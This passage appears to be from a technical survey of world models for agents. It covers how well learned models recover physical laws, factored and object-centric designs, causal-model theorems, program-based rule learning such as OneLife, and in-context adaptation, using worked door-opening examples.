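A model that had learned the laws of motion would not need to see every combination of conditions in training, because the laws cover them all. But accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has learned those laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that a model can predict what happens next without being able to state a rule that anyone could check. A score of 91% against 90% also doesn't show what the better model can do that the other can't.

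In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on a simulated two-dimensional world of plain shapes that obeyed laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The models were perfect on situations like those in training and improved with scale on new combinations, but failed outside the training range. The researchers found that the models copied the closest training example, where closeness depended first on colour, then on size, velocity and shape, in that order. A model that worked this way, trained on red doors that swing and blue doors that slide, might predict that a red sliding door will swing.

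Kepler could predict planetary orbits from their geometry, while Newton's law of gravity explained them and also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to study a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, even in systems it had not seen.

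They then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet, which is easy to calculate from the masses and distances. Its predictions were inaccurate. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had the true state, so the search method did not cause the failure.

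Their more general test, which needs no formula, is to train copies of a model on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then examine how each copy extends those answers to new cases. If the model relies on the state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same answer, and histories that lead to different states should usually get different ones. Each of these is scored separately, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative. On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model's preferred next move was still legal about 90% of the time.

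Vafa and colleagues found that the trained models tended to merge different boards that allow the same next moves. A model doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict the next move. Similarly, a model trained only on whether a push opens a door doesn't need to distinguish a locked door from a jammed one, since neither opens, but the difference matters once the robot has a key. In the study, models that scored better on the test also learned to answer new questions about the board more easily, such as which player has more pieces.

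Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues' model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones at the start of training, so the model had to learn the map of space from data. It only partly succeeded. A linear function recovered the true coordinates from the model's internal codes with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. In a simpler test, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

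They removed the bins, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up in rollouts. The model then learned to fit ellipses. To get from ellipses to forces, they shortened the history the model could see. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

so two positions and a rule for the acceleration are enough. With a long history, the model can instead fit a curve to the past points and continue it. With a short one, Liu and colleagues found that it learned something like the force.

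This shows that general assumptions, such as that nearby points are similar, can determine whether a network finds a law. The setting was easier than the original, though, because it had one planet and the same gravitational pull in every example. When the sun's mass varies and is hidden, the model needs at least three positions to infer it, because two give the planet's velocity but not its acceleration. A short window encourages a simple rule, but it also discards evidence that an agent can gather only over time about hidden properties, such as how a door is hinged.

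### Tests on large video models

Large video generators are trained on far more data than these small models. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3, asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can produce a video consistent with gravity and momentum. Such examples are hard to interpret because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes, a generated apple may fall because the model has learned dynamics or because the text prompt asked for a falling apple.

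*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes a way to avoid the ambiguity. The researchers run videos from a physics simulator, where every physical quantity is known, through three models of 5 to 14 billion parameters. They leave the prompt empty and train *probes*, small networks that read the quantities from the models' internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to predict, which is why Vafa and colleagues examined how models learn new tasks instead.

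*Apple-π* (2026) tests the generated videos directly. Some cases involve a single law, such as gravity or momentum. Others chain several, so the position and speed produced by one law become the starting point for the next. Current video models generally did worse on the chained cases. This resembles the contact failures in AnyGoal, where an action's effect also depends on exactly what came before.

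The models also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes governed by the same laws. *Apple-π* attributes this drop mainly to failures to identify and track objects under realistic visual conditions. Models with stronger components for understanding images scored higher overall, but they lost accuracy on real footage too.

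## Models built from parts that can be recombined

Nam and colleagues argued that a world model needs a structure that lets it reuse what it has learned. One candidate is a *factored model*, which is made of separate mechanisms that each depend on only a few variables. Each mechanism's inputs can then all be ones it was trained on, even when the situation as a whole is new.

Suppose a robot moves through a building with rooms in ten colours, where some doors open by pushing and others by pulling. A single table needs a row for every combination of colour, door type and action, or 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 rows. A factored model needs 4 rows for doors, one for each door type and action, and 10 rows for colour, because a room's next colour depends only on its present one. If the robot has never met a pull-door in a green room, the single table has no data for that combination. The factored model uses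 data from pull-doors in other rooms, and its prediction is right as long as colour has no effect on doors.

The saving grows with the number of variables. With ten yes-or-no facts about a door and five actions, filling a complete table took about a million attempts. If each fact's next value depends on only two of the facts and the action, each mechanism has 4 × 5 = 20 rows. Every attempt adds an entry to all ten mechanisms, so 4,000 evenly spread attempts give each row 200 tries. With twenty facts, the table needs about a billion attempts, while the factored model still needs 4,000.

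The learner has to know which variables matter, though. Suppose every pull-door the robot has met was in a blue room and every push-door in a red one. A door mechanism that depends on the hinge and one that depends on the colour fit these recordings equally well, and both need a table of four rows. They predict different results for a push-door in a blue room. If the wrong action never works, one successful push on such a door rules out the colour mechanism, which any number of doors like the earlier ones could not do.

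### AnyGoal's proposition

Nam and colleagues state the general principle as a proposition. Let z_k be one of the K numbers that describe the state, such as a block's angle. Its next value is

z_k′ = T_{k,r}(u_k)

where u_k is the short list of state and action variables that affect z_k, and r is the *regime*, such as free motion, contact or grasping. The proposition has four assumptions:

1. The state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and a new goal changes the agent's behaviour but not the transition distribution.
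2. The learner can tell which regime it is in and which variables belong in each u_k, and training makes each mechanism accurate on the inputs that occurred in training.
3. Each u_k is a small, fixed set of variables.
4. In every regime, each u_k that comes up in the new task also occurred in training, even if the complete combination of state and action did not.

If ε_k is the largest error of mechanism k on its training inputs, the error of the whole prediction in the new task is at most

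√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

By assumption 4, no mechanism receives an unfamiliar input, so each is wrong by at most ε_k. The total squared error is the sum of the mechanisms' squared errors, so if 25 mechanisms are each accurate to within 0.01, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.05. This bound applies to a single step, not a rollout.

Assumption 2 causes most of the difficulty. The blue and red rooms satisfy the others, but the recordings don't show whether the hinge or the colour belongs in u_k. Nam and colleagues offer the proposition to illustrate what would be sufficient. It provides no way to find the mechanisms or the regimes, and it doesn't cover an interaction that never occurred in training.

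Whether assumptions 3 and 4 are realistic depends on the choice of variables. While the agent in Push-T is touching the block, the block's next position depends on nearly all of the seven numbers that describe the agent, the block and the action, so a mechanism that uses those numbers does little to reduce the combinations the model must cover. But how the block turns and slides depends mainly on the agent's position and movement relative to the block, which take only four numbers to describe. If each number is divided into ten ranges, this reduces 10 million combinations to 10,000.

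### Adding up separate effects

When a function is a sum of separate effects, a learner can work out some combinations it has never seen. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, note that even a neural network with two layers has no guarantee of being right outside its training range unless one assumes more. They prove a guarantee for functions of the form

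f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each fᵢ can be any function of its own part of the input. Each part must have roughly the same distribution in the new data as in the old, though the combinations can differ much more. The covariance matrix of the parts must also be well-conditioned, which means roughly that no part is nearly a linear function of the others.

Suppose the force needed to open a door is the sum of one amount for the door's weight and another for its handle. A light door with a lever needs 20 newtons, a heavy door with a lever 50, and a light door with a knob 30. A heavy door with a knob then needs 50 + 30 − 20 = 60 newtons, even though the robot has never encountered one.

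Without the light door with a lever, the robot's training data contains only heavy doors with levers and light doors with knobs, as it did when the robot first faced a heavy door with a knob. Weight and handle are then perfectly correlated, so the covariance matrix cannot be inverted and Dong and Ma's condition fails. The robot knows only that heavy plus lever is 50 and light plus knob is 30, which leaves the force for a heavy door with a knob undetermined. A single light door with a lever would be enough to determine it. Additivity therefore reduces the number of combinations a learner has to see, but the learner still needs some that separate the factors.

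Many effects don't add. The turning effect of a push on a door is the force multiplied by the distance from the hinge:

| | 0.2 m from the hinge | 0.8 m from the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons | 2 | 8 |
| 50 newtons | 10 | 40 (not in the training data) |

An additive model predicts 10 + 8 − 2 = 16 for the missing entry, which is less than half the true value. If the learner knows that the two effects multiply, it can take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and get 10 × 8 / 2 = 40. But the three recorded entries fit both rules perfectly, so the learner can't tell from them which rule is right and has to assume one.

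Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, classify interactions by how complicated they are. Two variables x and y have no interaction if they never affect the same output. They have at most a *first-order* interaction if they may affect the same output but the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, which is the additive case. They have at most a *second-order* interaction if that derivative can be nonzero but doesn't itself change with x or y. For two single numbers, this means that

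f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c·x·y

for some functions a and b and one constant c. The turning effect is of this kind, with c = 1. A learner can estimate c from any small region where both variables change. For forces of 10 and 20 newtons at 0.2 and 0.4 metres, the turning effects are 2, 4, 4 and 8. An additive function would have 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the actual result of 2 must come from c × 10 × 0.2, which gives c = 1. The missing entry is then the additive prediction of 16 plus 1 × 40 × 0.6 = 24, or 40.

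Brady and colleagues prove that this kind of recombination is possible for interactions up to second order, and conjecture that it extends to higher orders. Their main assumption is that parts of the same concept interact in more complicated ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can move without changing the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. This difference allows a learner to work out which variables belong together.

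This scheme does not cover abrupt changes. Suppose the robot's gripper slips off a knob when it pulls harder than 40 newtons. The heavy door with a knob needs 60 newtons, so the robot cannot open it, even though the weight and the handle are both familiar and their effects on the required force add. Assumption 4 of AnyGoal's proposition fails here because the grip mechanism depends on both the handle and the force, and training never included a knob with a force above 40 newtons.

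### Recombining what a camera sees

Brady and colleagues study how objects combine to make an image, but the same algebra applies to transitions. Two related papers study images formed by adding separate pictures, one for each object.

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state into an image. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study decoders that draw each object separately and add up the results. If the true images also have this form and vary in a sufficiently nonlinear way, a decoder that reproduces the training images exactly must have separated the objects. It also draws them correctly in every combination of positions that each occurred in training, even if they never occurred together. The positions in the training data may be correlated, but they must form one connected region.

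The test used images of two balls that move up and down, and no training image showed both balls high. An additive decoder could draw both balls high, while an ordinary one couldn't. On these unseen images, the learned codes matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one, averaged over ten training runs. The method fails when one ball hides the other, because the image is then no longer a sum of separate images of the balls. The guarantee also covers combinations that cannot exist, such as an open door and a cupboard standing in its path.

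A world model has to read new combinations of objects from camera images, so a decoder that draws them correctly isn't enough. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decoder can handle new combinations when the encoder can't. Training makes the encoder undo the decoder only on training images, so it may misread an image of a red square beside a blue triangle even if it has seen many of each separately. To fix this, they combine the codes of objects from different images, have the decoder draw the result, and penalise the encoder if it fails to recover the codes. They prove that this works if each pixel depends on only one object at a time, and it worked in tests on simple synthetic images. A loss of this kind might help with failures such as LeWorldModel's on Avoid-T, where the dynamics were learnable but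 the images were new.

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, review evidence that models designed to give each property its own latent variable still recombine properties very poorly. They find that models organised around objects do generalise to new combinations of an object's properties and to new sets of objects.

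### World models made of objects

An object-based world model represents a scene as a set of *slots*, short lists of numbers that each describe one object. In slot attention, a common method, the slots compete for patches of the image until each slot represents one object. The model then applies the same rules to every slot of the same kind, so whatever it learns from one door applies to all doors, and an extra door adds no new parameters. Some models also learn a graph of which objects affect each other.

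An early example is *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019). It gave each object its own latent vector and predicted the next vectors with a graph neural network, which passes information between pairs of objects.

The Factored Interactive Object-Centric World Model (FIOC-WM), which *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces, divides each object further. It has constant properties c, such as colour or mass, and changing ones d, such as position and speed. The changing properties of object i follow the rule

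dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

plus random noise, where a is the action and the sum runs over the objects j that interact with i at that moment. Each pair of objects can interact in a complicated way, since f_inter takes both as inputs, but the effects of several objects on one must add up. This is a real restriction. If a stuck door stays shut when either of two people pushes it, but opens when both push, the rule adds two effects of zero and predicts that it stays shut.

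FIOC-WM starts from a large pretrained image encoder and groups its output into slots. A loss term keeps the representation of each object's constant properties stable over time, and another network estimates which pairs of objects are interacting. A two-level policy then uses the model. The upper level chooses the next interaction, such as the arm touching the kettle, and the lower level finds the movements that achieve it.

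The researchers tested it in simulation. In most tests, it learned from 2,000 episodes recorded by a trained policy and then practiced further in the environment. They compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which use world models without objects, and with EIT, an object-based agent that has no world model. The table gives success rates in percent. In the Fetch tasks, a robot arm pushes cubes and flips switches.

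| New situation | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: new colours | 91 | 92 | 95 | 90 |
| Fetch: pushing three cubes instead of two | 86 | 83 | 79 | 81 |
| Fetch: pushing and switching in one task | 81 | 73 | 65 | 66 |
| Kitchen: a new sequence of chores | 73 | 65 | 62 | 59 |
| Household: a peach of a new colour and size | 79 | 70 | 65 | 62 |
| Tabletop: seven objects instead of five | 70 | 65 | 63 | 58 |
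| Fetch: three objects, as in training | 93 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Fetch: six objects | 81 | 77 | 62 | 54 |
| Fetch: eight objects | 70 | 62 | 53 | 44 |

The last three rows are the clearest evidence for object-based designs. All four agents did about equally well with the three objects they had trained on, but with eight objects the two object-based agents kept much more of their performance. EIT gets most of that advantage without a world model, so much of the benefit seems to come from dividing the scene into objects.

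FIOC-WM's lead over EIT is less certain. With seven tabletop objects, FIOC-WM scored 70 and EIT scored 65, but each score varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs. The kitchen, household and tabletop tests also allowed extra practice on the new task, equal to 5–10% of the original training, so they measure quick learning as well as recombination.

Object-based models don't always perform better. Both world models without objects matched or beat FIOC-WM on the original Fetch pushing task, and TD-MPC2 handled new colours better than FIOC-WM did. Colour doesn't affect how cubes move, so a model only has to ignore it, which an unstructured network can also learn to do. FIOC-WM was slightly worse than DINO-WM at predicting images in the kitchen and household environments. Grouping image features into objects also made colour and shape harder to recover, until FIOC-WM's separate code for constant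 properties restored them.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system and measured success with seven tabletop objects. The success rate fell from 70% to 64% without the split into constant and changing properties, and to 52% when the model treated every pair of objects as interacting. It fell to 48% when the world model learned from random actions instead of actions from a trained policy, and to 42% when a single policy replaced the two-level one. The interaction graph clearly mattered, but the source of the training data mattered slightly more, and how the agent used the model mattered most.

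Learning the graph becomes harder as the number of objects grows. In a simple world of moving shapes, the learned graph's error, a normalised count of the links that differed from the true graph, rose from 0.12 with four objects to 0.32 with ten. Inferring the graph from a network's attention weights instead gave errors of 0.15 and 0.48 for the same numbers of objects.

### What coping with change requires

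A factored model can also help when the world itself changes. If a building's owner replaces all the locks, the robot should need to relearn only how the locks work. This works if each part of the model describes how causes produce an effect, so that changing one part leaves the others as they were. A *causal model* has this property. It consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

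*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. In the paper's setting, the agent makes one decision to maximise a known payoff. A change may set a variable to some value, or shift its value in a way that doesn't depend on other variables, as when someone moves an object. It may also be a mixture that applies one of several such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise under it. Its *regret* is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible decision.

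An agent's decisions can reveal its causal knowledge. Suppose a robot chooses between a door, worth 1 if it is unlocked and 0 if it is locked, and the stairs, which are always worth 0.6. The door is more often unlocked when a guard is on duty. An observer wants to know p, the probability that the door is unlocked if someone posts a guard there. The observer asks which the robot would choose if, with probability q, someone unlocked the door, and otherwise someone posted a guard and left the lock alone. The door would then be worth q + (1 − q)p on average. If the robot switches from the stairs to the door at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6, so p = 0.5.

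The observer can repeat the procedure with the guard sent away. If the probability changes, the guard's presence affects the lock. If it doesn't, the correlation has another source, such as a manager who posts a guard whenever the door is unlocked. Recordings of guards and locks can look identical in the two cases, so a robot needs causal knowledge beyond those recordings to choose correctly in both.

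An imperfect agent's behaviour gives a less precise estimate of p. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.04, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.12 and q = 0.28, which puts p between 0.44 and 0.55. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, but weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out nearly optimal decisions under such changes, whatever its payoff.

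The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with all mixtures of changes to all the relevant variables, and at least some changes must alter the best decision. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. The theorem also covers only variables that influence the payoff, so an agent need not know anything about wall colour if colour never affects it.

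For a robot that opens doors, the most important restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables its payoff depends on, since opening a door does affect them. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases, because this assumption mainly simplifies it. The later theorem by Richens and colleagues covers actions that change the state, but its agent faces new goals in an unchanged world. They suggest that handling new goals and handling new environments may require different degrees of causal knowledge.

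Neither theorem provides a way to learn the model. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for performance in many environments gives it an incentive to learn causes, but it will still fail if its training data don't determine them. A robot that has met only blue rooms with pull-doors and red rooms with push-doors has such data, however strongly its training rewards success elsewhere. Like the later theorem, this one concerns only what an observer could reconstruct from the agent's decisions, so it would also apply to a large unstructured network that coped with the changes.

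### Built-in structure or more data

Instead of designing a model around objects, researchers can rely on scale, using large pretrained encoders and varied data. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that deep networks have many useful built-in assumptions besides causal ones, and that these may be enough in many practical settings. They cite a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. Vafa and colleagues' tests of a similar transformer suggest that such a representation can be incomplete.

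*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares the two approaches by training systems to answer questions about images from three simulated worlds, then testing them on unseen combinations of object properties. Object-based encoders did better on the harder combinations and needed fewer images. Ordinary encoders did better only on the easier ones, and usually needed much more computing power in the part of the system that answers the questions. They matched or overtook the object-based encoders only when the training data were both large and diverse. These results concern recognising what is in an image. Predicting what actions do to objects may be harder, because contact creates interactions that a list of the objects' properties leaves out.

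The evidence from world models is mixed too. With DINO-WM's pretrained encoder, planning success still fell sharply on Avoid-T, although it rose on Cube-Hop. In the FIOC-WM study, giving DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 the same kind of pretrained features changed their success rates by at most 4 points in either direction, and both remained behind FIOC-WM. That comparison covered only three tasks, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the world model's structure because FIOC-WM also had a different policy.

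The choice between a factored model and an unstructured network depends partly on what happens when the assumed structure is wrong. Suppose the fire system in a new building locks the red doors at night. A factored model whose door mechanism leaves out colour will make the same averaged prediction for red doors as for others, however many it sees, while an unstructured network can learn the connection from enough examples. With little data, the factored model is still likely to be better, because it doesn't have to learn that each of the other colours is irrelevant.

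The two approaches also work together. FIOC-WM relies on scale for recognition, taking its visual features from a large pretrained encoder, and adds a structure of objects and interactions that can be recombined. It still depends on a pretrained method for finding objects, and its interaction rules work mainly for the object categories in its training data, so a version trained only on hinged doors would have no reliable rule for sliding doors.

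## Learning new rules from a few interactions

A robot that has encountered only hinged doors pushes a sliding door, then pulls it, and the door doesn't move. No combination of the hinges, weights and handles the robot knows about predicts a door that slides, so the robot has to learn a new rule, perhaps from only a few trials.

An agent needs fewer trials when each one tests several rules at once. Suppose the robot can think of 16 ways the door might move, exactly one of them is right, and the door never sticks. Testing them one at a time could take 15 trials. If every trial ruled out half of the remaining candidates, four would be enough, and twenty would find the right rule among a million. Rocking the handle gently in several directions comes closer to halving the candidates than shoving it hard in one direction.

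However, the right rule has to be among the candidates, and an engineer who never thought of sliding doors won't have listed a rule for them. Recent systems get their candidates from a language model, which was trained on text describing many kinds of doors.

### Rules written as programs

A language model can write a rule as a short program, such as "if the robot slides the handle left and the door is unlocked, the opening widens by 10 cm". The system then runs the program on recorded transitions and compares the program's predictions with what happened.

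WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) has a language model write one program for the whole environment and debug it whenever its predictions contradict the data. The program is deterministic, so it can't represent a door that sticks one time in ten. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) combines many small weighted programs and can represent random outcomes. It worked on Atari games, but it used more than 30 prompts tailored to kinds of mechanics that its designers had identified in advance, and people supplied the goals.

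Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help in *One Life to Learn*. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. The episode ends if the player dies. OneLife receives no reward or goal, but it gets the complete game state as structured text, so it doesn't have to interpret images or infer hidden facts.

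A language model chooses the actions. It is told to trigger as many different if-then effects as possible. It is also told that the world contains hostile creatures and things to craft, but not given any of the specific rules. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions.

OneLife then goes through the record step by step. When part of the state has changed, it gives a language model the action, the states before and after it, and a list of the differences, and asks the model to write one or more *laws* in Python. A law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives a probability distribution for a few attributes. For example, one law applies when the player acts on a stone tile while carrying any pickaxe, and its effect adds one stone to the inventory.

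### Weighting the laws

Many proposed laws are wrong, and some conflict. In the skeletons' case, the language model wrote one law in which they stand still and another in which they stay or step either way with equal probability. OneLife combines such laws by multiplying their predictions:

P(o = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

Here o is one attribute, such as a skeleton's horizontal position. The term φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. The product includes only laws that predict that attribute and whose preconditions hold.

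Suppose the standing-still law gives a skeleton a 90% chance of staying and a 5% chance of each step. The other law gives each outcome one third, so it doesn't affect the result. At a weight of 1, the standing-still law makes staying 18 times as likely as a step to the left. At a weight of 0.38, staying is only 18^0.38 ≈ 3 times as likely, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%. At a weight of 0, the law has no effect. If the recorded skeletons stayed 60% of the time and stepped each way 20% of the time, maximum likelihood would choose a weight of 0.38.

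Each recorded step updates the weights of only the laws that made a prediction about it. If the player walks right while a zombie moves left, the step updates the weights of the laws for walking and for zombies, but not those for crafting.

OneLife treats the attributes as independent once the state and action are known, which can produce impossible states. The random law for skeletons predicts horizontal and vertical position separately, with three possible values for each. Four of the nine combinations are diagonal steps, so if a skeleton can move along only one axis at a time, the law assigns nearly half its probability to moves that never happen.

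### How well OneLife predicts

Khan and colleagues wrote short scripted scenarios that exercise each of the game's mechanics. For every step in them, they generated between 6 and 10 false next states, in which the player might teleport or receive the wrong tool. A good model should give the true next state a higher probability than any of these. They also sampled a prediction from each model and counted the edits needed to turn it into the true state. To compare ways of combining laws, they applied PoE-World's method to OneLife's own recordings and proposed laws. The results are averages over ten trials:

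| Method | True state ranked first | Average of 1/rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.32 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.26 | 27.2 |
| PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 0.35 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.48 | 8.8 |

OneLife ranked the true state higher than PoE-World's method did in 16 of 23 scenarios, but ranked it first less than one time in five. An average score of 0.48 is about what a model would get if it always ranked the true state second. Learning the weights improved the ranking but made the sampled predictions slightly worse. WorldCoder probably scored zero because its program predicts a single outcome and assigns no probability to any other, and zombies rarely move exactly as predicted.

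The researchers also wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran all six inside the learned model. The model predicted a higher reward for the better plan in every task, although some plans took more than 30 steps. Random guessing would pick the better plan in all three tasks one time in eight. In two tasks the predicted rewards matched the real ones exactly. The third task compared making a sword first with fighting zombies at once. The real rewards were 2.0 and 1.0, but the model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, so it considerably overestimated the reward for fighting unarmed. This is an easy test, because a planner that searched freely would also find plans whose rewards the model overestimates.

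Khan and colleagues identify exploration as a significant bottleneck. The explorer often fails to discover what the advanced tools require, and it forgets what it learned earlier in the episode. The language model may generate laws by analogy for recipes the player never tried, but the recorded steps cannot raise or lower the weights of those laws.

### Why a short rule reaches beyond its data, and when it misleads

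The law for mining stone adds one to the player's stone count. A law learned from an episode in which the count never passed 5 can therefore still make a prediction for 50, while a table of observed counts would have no entry for it. To encourage this kind of generalization, OneLife's instructions call for relative changes instead of fixed values, and for laws about types of object instead of individual objects.

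A short rule is also less likely to fit by accident, because there are few short rules. If each wrong rule makes a mistake on 10% of trials, the probability that it fits all n independent trials is 0.9ⁿ. With 32 wrong candidates, 62 trials are enough to make the chance that any of them fits every trial less than 5%. With about a million candidates, the number that can be written in 20 bits, it takes about 160 trials, so multiplying the number of rules by more than 30,000 less than triples the trials needed.

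That calculation covers only new trials that resemble the old ones. A prediction for 50 stones also depends on the true rule being the same at 50 as at 5. If every sliding door the robot has encountered had its handle on the right and moved left, then "slides left" and "slides away from the handle side" fit the data equally well and are about equally short, but they predict different directions for a door with its handle on the left.

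One of OneLife's published laws lets the player make a stone pickaxe from one piece of wood and one stone, but omits the game's requirement that a crafting table be nearby. If the player made its pickaxe beside a table, that success is consistent with both a law that requires a table and one that doesn't. A planner using the law without this requirement will try to make pickaxes where there is no table.

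A failed attempt away from the table would reveal the missing condition, but OneLife proposes new laws only where something changed, and a failed attempt leaves the inventory as it was. The failure can lower the faulty law's weight but doesn't add the table to its precondition. WorldCoder rewrites its program when an observation contradicts it, but it can't handle randomness.

### A frozen network that reads recent transitions

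Researchers can also train a network in advance so that it adjusts its predictions to recent experience without writing a rule or changing its weights. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this in MechanismGrid, a 17 by 17 grid with obstacles in which an agent can move in four directions or wait. A rule that isn't visible in the image alters how the agent moves. It may turn every command by 90 degrees, add a wind that blows the agent south, or block horizontal movement in even rows.

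The network predicts the next state from the current state and action, using a separate set of transitions, called the *context*, produced by random actions under the same rule. It extends LeWorldModel with an attention step that compares the current state and action with every transition in the context. After training on nine single rules, it was tested on ten pairs of rules that had never occurred together. Accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 transitions.

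With a second set of models, the researchers altered the context to find out what the network uses. They also measured how often a planner using each model reached its goal:

| Context | Prediction accuracy (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Actions shifted from one record to the next | 40.2 | 7.4 |
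| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Records from another map helped as much as records from the same map, so the network was using the effects of the actions and not just recognising the scene. Records made under the wrong rules led to worse results than having no records.

A model's overall accuracy can improve even when it fails to learn a new rule. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues left the even-row gate out of training but kept gates on odd rows and on columns. With 256 transitions of context, overall accuracy under the unseen gate rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But on the 507 test moves that the gate should have blocked, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model often predicted movement through the gate.

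These 507 moves were about 12% of the test, so the model must have been right on more than 99% of the others. Its predictions were close to what would happen in a world without a gate. If the context contained a similar share of blocked moves, about 30 of its 256 records showed the gate blocking a move, so the model had evidence for the rule but did not learn it.

The method can generalize somewhat beyond the training range. In PointMass, where the agent pushes a mass around, the researchers trained with forces two and three times the standard strength and tested at four times, in both the normal and reversed directions. Context raised the planner's success rate from 10% to 53% in the normal direction and from 22% to 48% in the reversed one.

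Context generally became more useful as training compute increased, but in MechanismGrid the gain in goals reached from context peaked at 46 percentage points and fell to 27 for the model with the most training. Over the same range, prediction error kept falling on single rules but rose on unseen pairs, which suggests that the model was specialising in the rules it practised. The test rules were all variations or combinations of familiar ones, so the study doesn't cover new kinds of rules, such as a sliding door for a network trained on hinged doors.

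### Updating the model while planning

A robot can also keep training its model during a task. *AdaJEPA* (2026), by Ying Wang and colleagues at New York University, plans with the current model, carries out the first action, trains the model on the observed transition, and then plans again. According to *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), AdaJEPA trains on a limited number of its most recent transitions, minimises the squared error of one-step predictions, and restores its original weights after each task.

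Suppose a model predicts that a gripper commanded to move *a* centimetres will move β*a* centimetres. The model has β = 1, but the true value on a worn motor is 0.5. After a command of 4 cm, the squared error is (4β − 2)², and its slope with respect to β is 32(β − 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.01, each gradient update on this example removes 32% of the remaining error in β, so five updates bring β to about 0.57.

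A neural network shares its weights across situations, so an update can also worsen its predictions in other situations. An agent that has only tried pushing and pulling a sliding door also has no data on what happens when it slides the door. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* argues that updates should improve planning as well as reduce prediction error. Its method keeps the planner's candidate action sequences fixed while adapting the model, and recalculates their predicted outcomes as the weights change.

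### Rules given in words

Sometimes a person can tell the robot that the door slides. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) presents LED-WM, a world model that reads such descriptions. Nguyen and Lee tested it on MESSENGER, a game on a 10 by 10 grid. In the standard version, the agent has to collect a message from one character, take it to another and avoid a third. A manual gives each character's role in one sentence, for example that the ferry chasing the agent is an enemy.

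LED-WM has to match each sentence to the right symbol on the grid. An attention step compares each sentence with a character's learned identity and a measure of whether the character has been moving towards or away from the agent. It then puts the matching description in the character's place on the grid. The model predicts what follows, and a policy learns inside the model.

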